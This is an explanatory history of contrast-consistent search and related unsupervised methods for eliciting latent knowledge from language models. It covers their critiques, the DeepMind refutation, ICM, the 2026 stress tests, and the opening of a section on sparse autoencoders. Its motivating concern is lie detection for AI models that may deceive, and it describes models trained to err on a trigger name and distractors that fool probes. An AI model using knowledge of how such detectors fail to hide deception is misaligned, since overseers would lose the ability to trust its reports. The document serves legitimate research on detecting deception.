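Suppose the model has only one activation per text. Across all questions, this activation averages 3.0 for "Yes" texts and −1.0 for "No" texts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. For the Paris question, it is 4.1 after "Yes" and −1.7 after "No", which normalize to 2.2 and −1.4. With *θ* = 1 and *b* = 0, the probe gives probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20. The consistency loss is (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.20² = 0.04, which total 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both would give a total loss of 0.25. To get a single answer, CCS averages *p(x⁺)* and 1 − *p(x⁻)*, which gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

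If *θ* were −1, the probabilities would be 0.10 and 0.80 and the answer would be "No", but the loss would be 0.02, lower than for the correct answer. The method can sort texts into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this without labels, but in their experiments they scored both ways of labelling the groups on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. A CCS probe therefore can't score below 50%, while other methods can.

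### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten question-answering datasets, which they converted into questions with two possible answers. The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, or asking the model each question without giving it examples. They also tried two simpler methods on the same pairs. Both take the difference between the two normalized activations in each pair and look for a direction that divides these differences into two groups.

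| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model (calibrated) | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| Direction of greatest variance | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Direction with two clear clusters | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

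*Accuracy in per cent, reported by Burns and colleagues.*

The headline result was an average gain in accuracy of four percentage points over asking the model directly. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from T5, where CCS was 12.7 points better, and on RoBERTa CCS was slightly worse. The average excludes T0, whose training included many tasks of this kind, and including it would shrink the gain to 1.2 points. CCS's accuracy also varied only about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

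A CCS probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, even when the answers changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative". Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets. Sometimes a single pair of texts was enough to train a good probe. These results make it unlikely that CCS was picking up a quirk of each dataset.

In the experiment closest to the method's purpose, Burns and colleagues put wrong answers at the start of the prompt to mislead the model. UnifiedQA's own answers became less accurate, but CCS stayed accurate when it used activations from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the question. When CCS used activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as that of the model's own answers. The encoder result is some evidence that CCS can recover information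 missing from a model's output. But Burns and colleagues noticed that correct answers at the start of the prompt had much the same effect, so the unfamiliar format may have confused the model. They did not test a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

### The reception

The paper quickly became popular among AI safety researchers. A reviewer of Burns's companion post recalled on the forum in January 2024 that OpenAI's alignment team was "very excited" about it and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI safety, called it "Very Dignified Work!" The reviewer had expected the method to fail and was pleasantly surprised. By the end of January 2023 the forum had an interview with Burns and a request for comments on ways to extend the paper. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, has a project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describing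 work that builds on CCS. Burns and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023.

Burns's claims were more careful than the enthusiasm suggests. In the companion post, he listed things the paper does not show, including that existing models have beliefs in a meaningful sense, that CCS can separate what a model believes from what a human would say, and that it can detect deception. He thought a future model would represent only a few "truth-like" features, such as what is true and what people think is true, and that one to three more bits of information would probably be enough to pick out the right one. Much of the later criticism concerned this guess.

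### The first reservations

Within weeks, a blogger who had written a favourable summary, *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, published a second post with reservations. The second post contained no new experiments, but several of its objections anticipated later results.

Some of the doubts were about how much CCS had achieved. At 71% accuracy, it was wrong 29% of the time, which is far too often for a question such as whether an AI system plans to harm people. Plain questions were perhaps too weak a baseline, because a prompt that told the model to answer accurately might have done as well as CCS. And the misleading prompts had seriously reduced the accuracy of only one of the six models, so they were a weak test of whether CCS was robust.

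The blogger also pointed out that Burns and colleagues had measured whether CCS gives correct answers, not whether it finds what the model represents as true. The correct answer and what the model represents as true could differ on exactly the questions for which people want the method. Language models are good at playing roles, so they might represent hundreds of points of view, each as consistent as the truth, whereas Burns expected a handful.

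The most technical objection was that normalization might not remove the difference between "Yes" and "No" texts. Suppose one activation is 1 for "Yes" texts and −1 for "No" texts, except that the sign is wrong at random 10% of the time. After normalization it is 0.33 for 90% of the "Yes" texts and −0.33 for 90% of the "No" texts. The averages are now equal, but the sign still matches the last word 90% of the time. A probe that used several such activations could achieve low values on both losses without any information about truth. Burns replied by email that in practice the method did not seem to find such features, and the blogger was satisfied.

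Commenters on the companion post also had doubts. One was not surprised that CCS could match the model's own answers, since a model probably represents something close to its output in a simple form.

### Roger's experiments

The first detailed experimental criticism, Fabien Roger's *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, appeared on 13 March 2023, about three months after the paper. Roger thought the research was promising but felt people had been "a bit carried away" by the results. Burns and Ye had answered many of his questions about their work. His experiments used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only those datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy.

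One of his results favoured CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, so CCS finds something the datasets have in common.

He next tested a baseline that the paper lacked. He took untrained probes with random weights and scored them by the paper's rule of keeping the better of the two versions. On some easy datasets they averaged 75%, so chance performance on those datasets was much higher than the 50% that readers would have assumed. Burns agreed that later work should use this baseline, but argued that CCS still beat it by a wide margin, since going from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors.

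Roger then tested whether CCS finds the only direction that predicts truth. He trained up to 20 probes in sequence, requiring each one's weights to be orthogonal to those of all earlier probes so that it could not use the same direction. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92% and the second 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, far more than Burns had suggested.

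Comments under his post showed that this conclusion was too strong. If 20 activations were all slightly noisy copies of the same number, 20 probes that each read a different one would be orthogonal to each other but give nearly identical answers. Burns similarly pointed out that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries will divide them. He wanted to know how many of the 20 probes classified texts differently, which Roger had not measured.

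Roger had also found that removing one direction, the difference between the averages for true and false texts, reduced every probe's accuracy to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature. That inference is weak too, because another commenter showed that artificial data with two separate predictive dimensions behave the same way. Neither experiment shows how many truth-like features a model has.

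Roger's measurements of the loss are more damaging. A probe that ignores the text and always answers 0.4 has a loss of 0.20. CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that on texts outside their training data. They often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, which the consistency loss is supposed to prevent, yet they usually picked the right answer. So their accuracy did not depend on the logical consistency that had motivated the method. Roger also found that a figure in the paper showing well-behaved probabilities used the training data, which was not disclosed. Burns promised to correct the caption but did not think the distinction mattered much, because a user could always include the questions of interest in the training data. A commenter replied that papers on unsupervised methods normally have a test set too.

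Finally, Roger added a few words after the answer, such as "That's right!" This made no difference on UnifiedQA. On GPT-J, the model in his study most like today's chatbots, it sometimes badly reduced the accuracy of CCS on the last layer's activations, but it didn't do so for a probe trained with labels. Activations from eight layers earlier were more reliable.

### Emmons and the role of the loss

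In May 2023, about five months after the paper, Scott Emmons (2023) argued in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search (CCS)* that the pairs of opposite answers accounted for nearly all of the method's performance. He thought most people had misunderstood why it worked. In conversation, researchers kept crediting the search for logical consistency and hardly mentioned the pairs.

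He ran no new experiments, because the evidence was already in the paper. Burns and colleagues had tried the two simpler methods, one of which was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the direction along which data vary most. PCA on the differences between the paired activations reached 97% of the accuracy of CCS, and the other method reached 98%. In the paper's revised figures (see the table above), both reach between 98% and 99%.

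Percentages of total accuracy make the methods look closer than they are, since guessing alone scores 50%. PCA beat asking the model by 2.9 points and CCS beat it by 4.0, so the new loss contributed roughly a quarter of CCS's improvement. The average omits T0, on which PCA was 12 points worse than CCS. Emmons suspected that some of the remaining difference came from the threshold between true and false rather than from logic. CCS can adjust this threshold through the constant *b*, while Burns and colleagues fixed it at zero for the other two methods.

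PCA does well for a reason that Emmons credits to Nora Belrose. Let *X* and *Y* be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

*Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]*

where *E* stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are extreme, which corresponds to confidence. The last makes the variance larger when the two scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If every pair scores either 1 and −1 or −1 and 1, the variance is 4. If the two texts always get the same score, it is 0. PCA therefore looks for almost the same thing as CCS without any mention of truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, the type of calculation that PCA uses, and got similar accuracy.

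Emmons was still enthusiastic about the pairs and recommended that others start with PCA, but his finding is bad for the original hope. If CCS had succeeded because truth obeys logical rules that few other features obey, researchers could have made it more reliable by adding more rules. PCA finds whatever varies most between the two texts in a pair. On easy questions that may be whether the answer is correct, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

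### A failure on simple sentences

The last major criticism of the period appeared on 30 June 2023, less than seven months after the CCS paper. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) applied CCS to Meta's LLaMA 30b, which, like GPT-J, writes text one word at a time. They used pairs of plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These pairs are closer to the idea behind CCS than the film reviews and news articles in many of the original datasets.

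The probes achieved a very low loss, but their accuracy ranged only from 50% to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. On the last layer, a small non-linear probe with a loss of 0.009 had learned to detect the word "not". It gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, although about half of each group were true. Normalization had failed much as the blogger had feared six months earlier.

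Levinstein and Herrmann also reported results for linear probes in a shorter forum version, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (2023), where these probes were 53% to 56% accurate with losses of 0.002 to 0.004. They blamed normalization only for the non-linear probes, so the linear ones must have reached a low loss in some other way. Overfitting is a likely cause, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small set of sentence pairs in many ways.

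CCS may not be solely responsible for the failures on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes with labels, and these did badly on negations too. On the last layer, a probe trained on other subjects classified 83% of ordinary scientific statements correctly but only 41% of negated ones. Training on the ordinary scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53%. Perhaps the late layers they examined do not represent the truth of negated sentences in a form that any simple probe can find. Burns and colleagues had said that CCS needs such a representation, but someone without labels can't check whether it exists. In this experiment, CCS reached a low loss even though the representation may have been missing.

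Levinstein and Herrmann also made a general argument that better normalization would not answer. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

*Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1*

For example, a probe could detect whether a statement is both true and something most people believe, and give the negation the remaining probability. It would be perfectly consistent but wrong about every truth that most people reject. Requiring probes to satisfy more laws of probability would rule out some of these alternatives, but far from all. Burns had already accepted that alternatives exist, but he and the two philosophers disagreed about how many there are and whether anyone could tell them apart without labels.

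### Repairs and changes of mind

As with attention, many researchers responded by trying to fix the method. *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023), a workshop paper, improved CCS's performance on models like GPT-J and used logical conjunctions to decide which group of answers is true. On 5 August 2023, eight months after the original paper, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) showed that CCS can fail when the training questions don't have equal numbers of each answer. All the original datasets were balanced, and balancing a dataset normally requires the labels that CCS is supposed to do without. In November, *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) found a different loss that seemed to make CCS slightly more accurate.

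Criticism of CCS came much faster than criticism of attention, which researchers had treated as an explanation for about four years before Jain and Wallace's paper. It helped that many of the critics read the same forum as Burns, who answered Roger's questions before publication and commented on Emmons's draft. They also had only one recent paper to examine, whereas attention heatmaps had appeared in hundreds.

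Burns was the first to revise his position in public. In a comment on Roger's post, he agreed with most of it, including that a random baseline was needed and that CCS was unsuitable for experiments that remove information from a model. He said that one of the results made him more hopeful of finding the right direction, and he did not become more pessimistic overall.

Other readers reported larger changes of mind, but much later. The January 2024 reviewer of the companion post was "reasonably confident" that the pairs drove the performance and no longer thought CCS in its original form was especially promising, but still encouraged more work on the problem. Someone replied to the review that many people had greatly overrated the results, partly because they misunderstood why the method worked. In January 2025 another researcher gave Emmons's post as the main reason for having lost enthusiasm.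 This researcher had been hopeful because CCS wrote the properties of truth into the loss, and the PCA figures undermined that hope.

These recollections can't date the change precisely because they all came after December 2023, when Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. The paper cites the blogger's reservations, Emmons's post and the study by Levinstein and Herrmann, so its readers encountered the earlier doubts along with the proof.

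## Contrast-consistent search: the refutation and its aftermath, 2023 to 2026

The proof came from Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and four colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, who had spent a long time trying to build a deception detector with CCS. The detector would have compared what a model represents as true with what it writes. By December 2023 they no longer thought CCS could identify what a model represents as true. They presented their evidence in a paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also stated how confident they were in a forum post.

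### A perfect score for any feature

Burns had hoped that few features besides truth would give a low CCS loss. Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can reach zero loss with any yes/no feature of the question. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and take a probe that gives

*p(x⁺) = h*

*p(x⁻) = 1 − h*

Both losses then vanish:

*L_consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0*

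*L_confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0*

The feature could be whether the question mentions an animal:

| Question | Mentions an animal? | *p* for "Yes" text | *p* for "No" text | CCS loss | Probe's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Is Paris the capital of France? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
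| Is Paris the capital of Spain? | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |

This probe has the lowest possible loss and gets half the questions wrong.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers any existing probe and any desired set of answers. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one, the proof replaces both of its probabilities *p* with 1 − *p*. Their sum still differs from 1 by the same amount, so the consistency loss stays the same. The original confidence loss does change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar and colleagues treated this as a flaw and used a symmetric version that rewards both. In the earlier Paris example, the right answer had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.20, and the wrong one had 0.10 and 0.80. With the symmetric version, the total loss is 0.02 for both answers.

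The theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that these probes can be linear or that training will find them. Most machine learning has a similar problem, since many classifiers can fit the same labelled examples perfectly. But labels at least exclude the classifiers that get those examples wrong, while the CCS loss excludes no set of answers. If CCS does find the truth, something other than the loss must explain why, perhaps that the truth is the easiest thing to find in the activations. Only experiments can settle whether it is.

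### What the probes found instead

Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments on Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), the T5 model that Burns had used, and a version of T5 further trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, a standard algorithm that they used to sort the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They trained each probe 50 times from different random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had reported only the run with the lowest loss. Only the wording of the prompt changed between the conditions of an experiment.

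In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of both film review texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, all three methods then classified the reviews no better than chance. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead, some of the CCS probes with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the information was still there, although the researchers tested that probe on its own training data, which can overstate its accuracy.

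The result did not hold everywhere. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means on Chinchilla mostly ignored the added words, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes one of them. The instruction-trained T5 was also more resistant to the added words.

The second experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then stated her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. On the instruction-trained T5, the prompt had to state her opinion five times to produce this result. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't show that the probes detected a belief of Alice's, because they may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched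 the word at the end of the text.

In the third experiment, Alice had a fixed attitude that the model had to infer. She was an anti-capitalist who identified the topics of texts correctly except when the topic was a company, when she deliberately answered wrongly. The prompt contained three worked examples of her behaviour and then a new text. On Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so someone training a single probe would have had roughly an even chance of getting Alice's answers. But PCA and k-means stayed accurate, and the instruction-trained T5 was unaffected.

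The fourth experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added no distraction. It compared a plain prompt with one that told a "Professor Smith" to read questions literally and avoid popular myths. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the professor prompt, even when the professor was left out. The differences were less consistent on the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues call these details of the prompt irrelevant, which is debatable, since an instruction to read literally can change which answer is right. Their stronger point is practical. Someone without labels can't tell which prompt works best, and the plain prompt, the natural default, was the worse choice.

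Finally, they measured how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For example, two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. This result fits Emmons's argument that the consistency loss adds little, but it is weaker evidence than the rest because any two reasonable methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions.

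### The objection in the comments

A commenter on the forum post thought the "Banana" result should have been impossible. The word appears in both texts of a pair, so a probe that detects it would give both texts the same probability. If both get 1, the probabilities add up to 2 and the consistency loss is at its maximum. The commenter therefore did not see how training to reduce the loss could produce such a probe.

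Rohin Shah, one of the six, replied that the probe had learned a combination of two features. Suppose one activation is +1 for texts ending in "positive. Banana" or "negative. Shed", and −1 for texts ending in "negative. Banana" or "positive. Shed". When the added word is "Banana", a probe that reads this activation gives the "positive" text a high probability and the "negative" text a low one, and it does the reverse for "Shed". Its loss is low, as the first theorem implies, and its final answer depends only on the added word.

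Normalization doesn't remove this activation, because subtracting an average of zero changes nothing. Half of the "positive" texts end in each word, so the activation averages zero across them, and the same is true of the "negative" texts. There is also no obvious way to strengthen normalization, because truth is a combination of two features too. A text is true when its last word matches the sentiment of the review, so removing every such combination would also remove the truth.

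The commenter accepted the logic but doubted that a language model would represent anything as pointless as "positive and Banana, or negative and Shed", a kind of combination that logicians call XOR, or "exclusive or". Shah had seen this in plots that were not in the paper, but described the idea that models often do it as speculation. The commenter then ran experiments to prove him wrong. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, published on 3 January 2024, reported that Shah had been right. One suggested explanation was that the combinations are accidental by-products of other computations. The finding made the outlook for CCS worse, because a model that represents arbitrary combinations of features contains far more wrong answers for a probe to find.

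### Putting numbers on a change of mind

The paper concludes only that existing unsupervised methods are insufficient. In the post, Farquhar and colleagues reported a poll of five of the team's six members. The five gave a probability above 95% that CCS would not directly help anyone implement an alignment strategy, and 70% that the same was true of the wider class of unsupervised methods that look for consistency.

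Researchers rarely publish such numbers, partly because a conference paper has no place for them and partly because a precise prediction is easier to hold against someone later. Odds of 7 to 3 against the approach are much less pessimistic than 19 to 1, though someone who knew only the theorems and experiments might have concluded that the approach was finished. Nobody polled the team while they were enthusiastic, so the size of their revision is unknown. The prediction also has no deadline and no test for what counts as "directly help".

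Farquhar and colleagues also reported a failed experiment. They had expected CCS to pick up other people's beliefs, and tried to show this with statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. The probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers thought the problem could be their code, their model, their data or the hypothesis itself. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a 90% to 95% chance of being right, and one gave it 75%. They said they had been more confident before the experiment.

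Their pessimism about the wider class depended on this hypothesis. Like the blogger who had raised doubts about CCS a year earlier, they expected a capable model to represent many points of view, whereas Burns expected a handful. They admitted they had no solid evidence that Burns was wrong. They also listed what would change their minds: a demonstration that a model stores its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, a loss with a strong logical argument that it picks out the model's own knowledge, or an objective way to check whether a method has found that knowledge.

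The person who chose the post for the forum's curated list commented that people had often presented CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in practical alignment research, and that "dozens of people" they knew of had wanted to start work on it in the previous year or two. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that much of the post's effect may have been on people who had not yet published anything. If they chose another topic, that decision would not show up in citations or announcements.

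### Latent knowledge with and without labels

Other work from the same period was more favorable to the idea that models contain latent knowledge. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob", such as accepting sums whose first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, a setup that resembles the situation that worried Burns.

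They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's errors averaged 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained on correct labels averaged 0.87 on Alice's. Mallen and colleagues then asked how much of this gap each method recovered:

*gap recovered = (AUROC − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)*

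The best probe trained with labels reached 0.79, closing 75% of the gap. So the models represented the right answers even when they wrote wrong ones, and fairly simple probes could find them.

CCS and PCA each recovered a respectable 54%. But in that test they were trained only on the easy questions in Alice's contexts, which people could have labeled anyway. An unsupervised method should have an advantage when it can also learn from questions nobody can label. When Mallen and colleagues trained on everything, CCS fell to 15% and PCA to 36%. They concluded that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". One advantage they did find was that CCS and PCA rarely switched to predicting the model's false output, whereas probes trained with labels sometimes did in later layers.

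EleutherAI used the same benchmark to test a successor to CCS that it had begun developing in spring 2023. The new method started from PCA, added a preference for directions that give paraphrases of a statement similar scores, and could also use some labels. Its best versions had an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.611 for PCA and 0.63 for taking the difference between the averages for true and false statements. All the best versions left out the term that rewards opposite scores for a statement and its negation, which was CCS's original idea. The team called the experimental side of the project "largely unsuccessful" and published the results for transparency.

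### Unsupervised elicitation returns

In June 2025 a group based mainly at the AI company Anthropic reported much better results with a different method. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did not look for a direction in the activations. They searched for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent, and then trained the model on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

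*score = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions*

The first term, mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label *yᵢ* from the others. The second penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It occasionally keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

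| Task | Trained on reference or human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent, reported by Wen and colleagues. The first column uses crowdworkers' labels for Alpaca and reference labels for the other two tasks.*

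ICM was also about 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. This is closer to the case Burns originally wanted, in which a model answers more accurately than its supervisors.

Wen and colleagues accept the DeepMind criticism of CCS and present mutual predictability as the answer to it, but the answer is logically unconvincing. If every example ended in "Banana" or "Shed", labels that matched those words would be perfectly predictable from each other. One of their own experiments illustrates the problem. They asked for the better of two poems, having secretly decided that any poem mentioning the sun was better, and ICM did no better than chance. ICM finds the concept that the prompt and examples make most salient to the model, which on ordinary benchmarks is usually the right one.

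The main claims also became more modest. The abstract in the first forum post, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, described an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku that outperformed its counterpart trained with human labels. The revised paper reports an assistant built on the larger Claude 4 Sonnet that matched its counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. A researcher who had called the work "very exciting" in the comments under the post later added that follow-up experiments had made them more sceptical about mutual predictability.

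Those experiments appeared in January 2026 in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues. They examined ICM's components and found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's predictions back to it as examples, and making them consistent, recovered 83% to 100%. When they ran the published ICM code on the chatbot replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%.

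They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. The consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers to a question had to share a label, so one obviously false answer could settle the labels of several harder ones. The 90.9% in the table may therefore be too high. When they adapted the idea behind ICM to probes, the probes were about as accurate as CCS. The large advantage over CCS that Wen and colleagues measured probably came largely from prompting and training the model, which CCS does not do.

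### The 2026 stress tests

Benchmarks on which simple methods do this well can't show whether a method would work where people need it, so many of the same researchers built harder ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and combinations of many probes on data in which something other than truth stood out.

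They began with a version of the Alice experiment, in which a character randomly agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The drop in accuracy therefore depended on how prominent the distraction was, as the DeepMind team had predicted.

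One of the tests that needed no inserted text used politicians' claims and similar statements, each labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method except combinations of PCA probes matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the "Banana" and "Shed" tests, because real data contain features like political leaning, and a user might overlook them.

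Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct answers in the training data, a known weak point of CCS. CCS performed surprisingly well when every maths solution it trained on was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right. Another task was to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe, and no method that learned from those examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. When they mixed maths with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods were often as confident about the opinions as about the maths. In a blog post on the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), they add that one prompting method marked every typically liberal answer as correct.

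Distractions hurt both the unsupervised methods and probes trained with labels on an easier task, although one of the probes did much better than the rest on malicious commands. The tests left out ICM itself, which took too much compute to run, and any method that retrains the model. The main concern with all of these methods is still that a failure could go unnoticed until it did serious harm, because people would use them where they have no correct answers to compare against.

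### The method and the goal

Researchers largely gave up CCS as a way to find out what a model knows, but they kept it as a baseline, and Mallen, Wen and Canavan and their colleagues all used it that way. A few kept trying to repair it. Laurito and colleagues (2024) sorted the pairs into clusters and normalized each cluster separately to reduce the effect of distractions such as Alice's opinion. Canavan and colleagues tried this too and found that it did not change their conclusions. EleutherAI's undated project page still lists CCS as the basis of its current work, despite the team's own negative results, so the page is poor evidence of what the team believes now.

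They kept pursuing the goal. Burns, who invented CCS, and Roger, one of its first critics, both helped write the ICM paper, and Roger also helped write the two later studies that cast doubt on it. Burns had changed approach by December 2023, when he and others published experiments on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. The DeepMind paper came out that same month, so it can't have prompted the change.

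The DeepMind team's estimates have held up well so far. Nothing since 2023 suggests that 95% was too pessimistic about CCS. The 70% estimate is harder to judge. ICM and its simpler relatives can elicit useful abilities from a model without labels, which is more than CCS achieved, but none of this work meets any of the three conditions that Farquhar and colleagues set for changing their minds.

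## The rise of sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2024

Contrast-consistent search looks for a single direction in a model's activations, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for thousands or millions at once. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction responds to. They wanted these directions because they had no good way to split a network into parts.

The texts that a neuron responds to often have nothing in common, even though neurons seem to be the natural parts of a model. Each neuron produces one of the numbers in a layer's activations, and researchers find the texts it responds to by collecting those that make that number large. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

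The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but they rarely interfere with each other because any one piece of text involves only a few concepts.

Researchers at Anthropic first tried to train models in which each neuron represented a single concept. They failed, even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has a single on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the model guesses between two words every time, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours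 the neuron that mixes two concepts. The team turned to extracting concepts from trained models instead.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a longer list *f*, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. These entries are the SAE's latents, which most papers call "features". The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

*f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)*

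*x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction of one latent, with its length fixed at 1, so the reconstruction *x̂* is a weighted sum of directions. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the average of

*L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ*

over a large number of activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of latents, so that most of them stay at zero for any given text, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

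Suppose a layer has only three activations and the dictionary has five latents. For one word the activations are *x* = (−1.2, 1.6, 1.0). The encoder compares *x* with each latent's direction and subtracts 0.1:

| Latent | Direction | Before ReLU | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (1, 0, 0) | −1.30 | 0 |
| French | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| DNA sequences | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −0.66 | 0 |
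| Questions | (0, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Lists | (0, 0, −1) | −1.10 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.9 times the French direction to 0.9 times the question direction and gets (−1.14, 1.52, 0.90), which is close to the original. A researcher can now interpret the three numbers as "a question in French". They could not have inferred this from the first activation alone, because French and DNA lower it by the same amount.

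The small error in the reconstruction lowers the total loss. With *λ* = 0.2, the loss is 0.02 for the error plus 0.56 for the latents, or 0.58. Latent values of 2.0 and 1.0 would reproduce *x* perfectly but give a loss of 0.60. SAEs of this type therefore underestimate how active their latents are, a bias called shrinkage, which researchers spent much of early 2024 trying to remove.

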